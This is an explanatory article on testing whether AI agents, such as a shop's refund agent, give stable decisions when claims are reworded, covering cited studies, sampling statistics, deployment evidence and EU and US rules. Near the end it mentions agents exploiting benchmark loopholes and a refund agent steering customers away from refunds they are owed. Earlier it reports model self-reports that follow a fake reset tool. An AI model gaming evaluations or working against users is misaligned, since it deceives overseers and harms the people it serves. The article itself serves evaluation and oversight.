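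That step can fail in two ways. If the model confuses the payment date with the delivery date, as in the earlier refund example, the program will refuse the refund every time. If the form has no field for the cause, "stopped charging after a fall" will look like a valid claim however the customer words it. The decision will then be stable but possibly wrong. A clinic's form could leave out a patient's tone in the same way.

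*ETC-Bench* (2026), which concerns rewriting transcripts, warns that a model that knows the language may still rewrite two variants differently when it sees them separately. It proposes giving the model explicit rules for the output, such as when to expand an abbreviation. *Semantic Caching for OLAP via LLM-Based Query Canonicalization (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a system that turns questions about business data into a fixed format with a limited vocabulary. When the model reports low confidence in its rewriting, the system doesn't reuse a stored answer.

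*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) tested a system in which a language model put logical arguments into a standard form and a program checked their logic. In one failure, the model selected an irrelevant sentence as a premise, so the form was wrong before the program ran. In another, the system turned an invalid argument into one that looked valid.

None of these three systems makes decisions about people or takes actions for them. The agents tested by Rewolinski and colleagues already did their calculations in code, but their conclusions still varied because they had to choose a method and interpret the results. Code should therefore help more with refunds, where the shop can write the rule in advance, than with an open scientific question.

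### Training on equivalent inputs

In their symmetry-enhanced training, Yao and colleagues start with a problem whose answer is known. A program shuffles the problem's lines, inserts irrelevant facts at random places and keeps the original answer. They then train the model on the original and new versions together. The method adds no computation when the model is used.

The impressive results in the table above are average accuracies, so individual answers may still have changed with the order. A smaller model also became less accurate on the hardest problems in solving order, dropping from 23.0% to 11.5%. The problems were artificial arithmetic and logic questions, and the researchers left paraphrasing for later work.

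Training a model only for consistency can leave it inaccurate. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained a model to give matching answers to paraphrased yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. It learned to answer "Yes" to every question, which made it perfectly consistent but no more accurate than guessing.

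When the researchers also trained the model to give the right answer, the share of answers that changed with the wording fell from 14.6% to 4.4% on 158 questions. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. On a second set of images, the share of changed answers fell less, from 13.6% to 7.8%. The researchers say the model was nearly undecided on their test questions, so its answers to ordinary questions would probably have changed less often even before the training.

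*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a model for accuracy and for giving similar answers to paraphrases of the same question. *RoParQ* (2025) found that training on paraphrases could make small models as consistent as much larger ones. Both methods were tested on question answering.

The best evidence for a system that acts comes from the simulated robot. Li and colleagues trained it for about an hour on the same demonstrations with reworded instructions. Before this training, a paraphrase lowered its score by 38 points. Afterwards, it scored 2 points higher with a paraphrase than with the original instruction. A control model given the same extra training with only the original instructions still scored 32 points lower with a paraphrase. The benefit extended to phrasings withheld from training,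 but it is unknown whether it would extend to an agent that reads policies and uses a database.

### Referring cases when the answers disagree

An agent can answer a case in two equivalent wordings, act if the answers match and refer the case to a person if they don't. This catches errors only where the answers differ. In the earlier example, the shop's agent contradicted itself on 20% of claims and wrongly refused both versions of another 5%, which made its error rate 15%. Sending the disagreements to a clerk who always decides correctly would reduce the error rate to 5%, but the clerk would have to read one claim in five and the agent would run twice on every claim.

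Referring unstable cases can still leave many errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined 50 sampled answers to each of a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1, a fairly old model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its most common answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so referring the 23% with less consistent answers would have lowered the error rate among the rest by only four percentage points.

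The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did better when it wrote out its reasoning. Referring the 41% of cases with less agreement would have cut the error rate among the rest from 42% to 28%. An organization therefore has to measure how well agreement predicts correctness for its own agent and task.

Agreement between repeated attempts is more useful alongside a check of the evidence. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), an agent makes several attempts to extract results from published studies. A result gets a "high" confidence label only if every attempt matches and the source clearly concerns the right group of patients.

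Human review can add a lot of work. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. Two of the systems had nearly the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's. The systems referred cases based on their own stated confidence, so a rule based on disagreement could require more or less review.

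If a shop votes and shows the clerk only the winning answer, such as "refuse", the clerk can't tell a narrow majority from a unanimous vote, which can be much more reliable. Suppose five independent runs each have a 70% chance of being right on any given claim. About 44% of votes will split three to two, and the majority in those will be right only 70% of the time, no better than a single run. A unanimous vote will be right 98.6% of the time.

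Rewolinski and colleagues report the whole spread of an agent's answers. On the data about Californian schools, the average answer was a weak yes, but the standard deviation was 19.9 points on the 100-point scale, so a single run could easily have given a no.

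## What should be shown before an agent is deployed?

An organization should not use an agent for consequential decisions until it can show that the agent's conclusions stay the same when only the wording changes, and change when a relevant fact does. It should also show that the conclusions are right often enough for the intended use, and decide what to do when the agent gives conflicting answers. A deployment case is a document that sets out this evidence and the plan for handling conflicts. None of the laws and official guidance discussed below explicitly mentions stability under rewording, so for now organizations have to demand the evidence themselves.

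### What goes into the case

The online shop could write its case for the refund agent like this:

| Part of the case | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and users | Approve or refuse a refund, with no clerk involved unless the agent refers the claim |
| Differences that must not matter | Phrasing, tone, typos, order of facts, date of the order, date format in the database |
| Differences that must matter | Days between delivery and the customer's report, cause of the fault, price paid |
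| System under test | The whole agent, with its instructions, its tools and a copy of the order database |
| Noise floor | Five runs of each claim in unchanged wording |
| Results | Average error rate, error rate for the worst-affected group of customers, and a list of every serious mistake |
| Rule for disagreement | If two wordings of a claim lead to different decisions, a clerk decides |

The shop should fill in the second and third rows before testing, so that it can't reclassify a detail after a failure. The shop lists the order date as irrelevant because the policy counts from the delivery date.

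Testing the model alone would miss mistakes in looking up the order. If a clerk handles some of the claims, the shop should also measure the final decisions, because those are what customers receive.

The best rule for handling disagreement depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a clerk's review costs €10, and 40% of disputed claims for a €20 product are invalid. Paying every disputed claim without review costs the shop an average of €8 per claim in undeserved refunds, less than the cost of a review. A clinic whose agent alternates between "see a doctor today" and "stay at home" should normally tell the patient to come in, because an unnecessary visit usually does less harm than a missed emergency.

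### Facts that should change the answer

An agent that gives every customer the same answer passes any test of rewording. Zhang and Guo changed questions only in ways that kept the right answer the same, so such an agent would have had an inconsistency rate of zero. Measuring accuracy can also miss the problem, because if 95% of the shop's claims are valid, an agent that approves every claim is right 95% of the time.

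The shop can catch this by changing one fact at a time:

| Version of the headphones claim | Right decision |
|---|---|
| Original: delivered on 2 May, reported on 21 May | Approve |
| Same facts, terse wording | Approve |
| Order date moved from 14 April to 1 March | Approve |
| Report moved to 5 June, 34 days after delivery | Refuse |
| Customer admits breaking the headphones by dropping them | Refuse |

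If a claim counts as passed only when the agent gets all five versions right, an agent that always approves or always refuses passes none. One that tosses a coin each time passes about 3%.

The agent can get some relevant facts only through its tools. If the customer's message doesn't give the delivery date, the shop can change that date in the test database from 2 May to 2 April, which should change the decision from approval to refusal. An agent that still approves the claim either didn't look up the date or didn't use it.

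Pairs of test cases on either side of a limit are especially useful. Under a 30-day reporting limit, for example, a report made on 1 June (day 30) is on time and one made on 2 June (day 31) is late, so the right decision changes. Researchers call such nearly identical test items contrast sets.

### How much do 300 clean trials prove?

Suppose the shop tests its agent on n claims, drawn independently from those its customers send, and finds no wrong decisions. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

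(1 − p)^n

The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If the agent completes 300 trials without a failure, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, because an agent that failed on 1% of claims would get through 300 trials without a failure only about one time in twenty.

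| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |

One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, and two failures raise it to 6.3. One wrong decision in 300 trials therefore supports a limit of only about 1.6%, and the shop would need about 474 trials with one failure to support a limit of 1%.

The same rule works for stability. If the shop gives the agent each of 300 claims in two wordings and the decisions always match, the shop can say that fewer than about 1% of claims would get different decisions when reworded this way. That result doesn't show whether the matching decisions are right.

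### Ten wordings of one claim are not ten trials

If the shop saves work by writing ten wordings of each of 30 claims, the resulting 300 runs may provide little more evidence than 30. The agent may succeed on all ten wordings of a claim or fail on all ten, depending on whether it understands the claim.

The earlier formula for correlated votes gives the size of the problem. If ρ is the correlation between failures on two wordings of the same claim, then

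effective trials = 30 × 10 / (1 + 9ρ)

| Correlation (ρ) | Effective trials | Failure rate ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

If a test finds no failures, the shop can't tell which row applies, because it would need some failures to see whether they come in clusters. The cautious choice is to count claims instead of runs and report a limit of 10%.

The ChatGPT Health test shows how misleading such repetition can be. Sixteen versions of the description all produced a crisis banner, and someone who treated them as independent trials would have ruled out a failure rate above about 17%. But the banner never appeared when the description included normal blood test results.

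The shop should test the agent on 300 different claims, each in the customer's own words, to estimate how often customers get a wrong decision. It also needs to test several wordings of the same claim to find out whether wording is the cause.

### Rare failures and worst cases

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose one in a thousand claims is about a battery fire, and the agent always treats these claims as ordinary refunds instead of alerting the safety team. A random sample of 300 claims has a 74% chance of containing none of them. Rewording each sampled claim ten times would not help, because rewording a claim about a charging fault does not make it a claim about a fire.

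The shop can test this danger directly by collecting or writing 300 different fire reports. If the agent handles all of them correctly, it probably mishandles fewer than 1% of fire reports, which is fewer than about one in 100,000 of all claims. This works only for dangers someone has thought of.

For the most severe failures, no practical number of trials is enough to show that they are sufficiently rare. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by the 3/n rule would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe. Limiting what the agent can do is more practical. If the payment software rejects any automatic refund above €100, the shop doesn't need to prove that the agent will never try to pay €10,000.

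The shop also needs separate results for each group of customers, but the worst group can look bad by chance. Suppose the agent errs on 5% of claims in every group, and the shop tests ten groups with 30 claims each. There is a 47% chance that at least one group will have an error rate of 13% or more in the test. The shop should retest that group on new claims before concluding that the agent treats it worse.

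Trials with ordinary messages also give little evidence of how the agent will handle people who search for a favourable wording. The shop can have staff try to get invalid claims approved, with up to 20 attempts per claim, and report the share of claims for which at least one attempt succeeds.

### More autonomy requires stronger evidence

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with the agent's autonomy. Programmers, for example, widely use AI coding assistants despite their inconsistency, because they can review the suggestions.

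Suppose the shop wants no more than 1% of claims to end in a wrong decision. Without a clerk, the agent may err on at most 1% of claims, and by the rule for clean trials it takes 300 clean trials to show this. If a clerk reviews every decision and corrects 80% of the agent's mistakes, the agent may err on up to 5%, and 60 clean trials are enough. This calculation leaves out correct decisions that the clerk wrongly overturns.

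The shop has to measure the 80% figure, since reviewers often miss mistakes. It could slip claims with known errors into the clerk's normal work and count how many the clerk corrects. If the true figure is 40%, the agent must get less than 2% of claims wrong, and the shop needs 180 clean trials.

An organization can also give an agent more autonomy in stages. Rabanser and colleagues suggest setting minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a contained pilot to real use. In the first stage, the shop's agent could draft decisions while clerks still decide every claim. If the clerks record their own decisions before they see the drafts, the shop collects hundreds of independent comparisons with little extra work. If they see the drafts first, some will simply agree with them, and the agent will look better than it is.

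### When to test again

The evidence applies to the agent the shop tested. A new model, a reworded instruction or a new tool creates a different system that may fail on different claims.

The agent can also start to fail when nobody has changed it. Suppose the delivery company switches its date format from "2026-05-02" to "02/05/2026". An agent that reads the new date as 5 February will count 105 days to the customer's report on 21 May instead of 19, and it will refuse the claim however the customer words it. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend rerunning tests at regular intervals.

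After each known change, the shop can first rerun its old test claims and look at every decision that differs. This is quick and often reveals which part of the agent has changed. But if developers have been adjusting the agent to pass those claims, a clean result is no longer strong evidence of how it will handle new ones, so the shop also needs fresh claims that the developers haven't seen.

Regularly checking a sample of real decisions between known changes can detect unannounced changes. If the failure rate has risen to 3%, a check of 100 claims has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. A sample of that size would probably miss a rise to 0.5%.

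### Why not ask the agent?

An agent's reports about itself can change for reasons unrelated to the task. Asking it whether the customer's tone affected its decision, or how sure it was, may therefore not be reliable, although it would be much easier. Szeider (2026) tested such self-reports from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*.

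Each model had to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt by adding a new requirement. With every tool call, the model also had to describe its current state and rate how unpleasant it was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In some runs, the model had a tool described as relieving "processing strain" by resetting its internal state. The tool only returned a message saying that the reset was complete. In the control runs, the model instead had a neutral tool for checking the system's status.

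After a model used the fake reset, its next rating was 1.17 points lower on average, although the task was still impossible. After the neutral tool, the average rating fell by 0 to 0.57 points, depending on the model. The reset had the larger effect in all four models, though for GPT-5.1 the difference could be due to chance.

In some runs, Szeider also told the models that such language was cosmetic and that they should report only on their task results. The ratings of Gemini and Grok still fell after a reset. Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a useful comparison.

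The models may have produced reports that fitted the story of relief without any matching change in their internal state. Or the tool's description may have changed their internal state, much as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain, and their reports may have reflected that change accurately. Szeider's experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but under either one the ratings did not track progress on the task.

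The study tested reports of internal states, not the reasons an agent gives for a decision, so it is only indirect evidence about the refund agent's explanations. But Szeider cites earlier work, closer to the shop's problem, in which irrelevant features biased models' written reasoning. To find out whether tone matters, the shop should submit polite and rude versions of the same claim and compare the decisions.

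A shop that refers claims to a clerk when the agent reports low confidence should test that signal too. Szeider suggests adding a meaningless message, such as "calibration complete", and checking whether the reported confidence changes. If it does, the shop can't rely on the signal to decide which claims to refer.

### What European law requires

The closest European requirement is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, under which high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" (European Commission, *Article 15*). They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people.

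The article does not mention rewording. A regulator could reasonably treat an agent's sensitivity to phrasing as an inconsistency that arises from interaction with people. But the requirement to perform consistently concerns the level of accuracy over time. On a literal reading, an agent that is right on 90% of claims every month meets it, even if it wrongly refuses a different random 10% of customers each month. Providers must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to state how often conclusions change.

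The required level also depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Recital 74* page. As rewording tests become routine, providers will find it harder to argue that they didn't need them. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, already lists documented error rates and reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions as suitable evidence.

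None of this is binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts the high-risk duties on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before their applicable date are generally covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

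The delay is partly due to late technical standards. Providers that follow the official standards can presume that they comply with the law, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. The standards still in development could define how to test whether conclusions hold steady when the input is reworded, which would fill much of the gap in Article 15.

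Many consequential agents will fall outside these duties. The high-risk examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts job applications, and a shop's refund agent resembles none of these.

### US guidance and medical software

American guidance on AI risk is mostly voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, advises organizations to show that a system is valid and reliable before they deploy it. It describes robustness as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances. Rewording the input is an obvious example, but the framework doesn't mention it.

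NIST has since started an initiative on standards for agents, partly because a lack of confidence in their reliability could hold back their adoption. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the initiative includes methods for testing agents, so it could produce a standard for stability.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including monitoring, shutdown and reporting, for incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take. None of the practices concerns rewording. If an agent refuses a valid refund because the message was terse, the mistake would not count as such an incident, because the agent stayed within its authority.

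Software that helps doctors make decisions can also fall under medical-device law. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of this software if it meets several conditions, including that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't mention rewording either, and this review may not reveal instability. Like the legal expert who found no fault in models' conflicting answers, a doctor could find the basis for a recommendation convincing even if another wording would have produced the opposite advice.

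### Can a supplier game the tests?

A supplier that wants a good result can train the agent on the test claims, choose easy rewordings, or repeat the whole test until the agent passes. If an agent fails on 1% of claims, each test of 300 new claims has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. A supplier that runs 20 such tests has a 63% chance of getting at least one result with no failures to show to buyers.

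Agents can also find shortcuts that nobody intended. Lassiter and Bent describe earlier research that found that agents often exploit loopholes to raise their benchmark scores, and that evaluations seldom detect this.

A buyer can make the tests harder to game by choosing the claims and wordings itself, keeping them secret, and requiring the supplier to disclose every test it has run. The buyer can also include tests that change a relevant fact, because an agent trained only to give the same answer every time will fail them.

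Rabanser and colleagues warn that organizations may use good scores to excuse an early release, and these precautions don't prevent that. An agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while working against what its users want. For example, a refund agent could persuade customers who are owed refunds to accept repairs instead, however they word their requests.

The shop can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which results would stop the release, and by giving the release decision to someone who doesn't gain from an early launch. If the agent passes the tests, that person should be allowed, but not required, to approve it.
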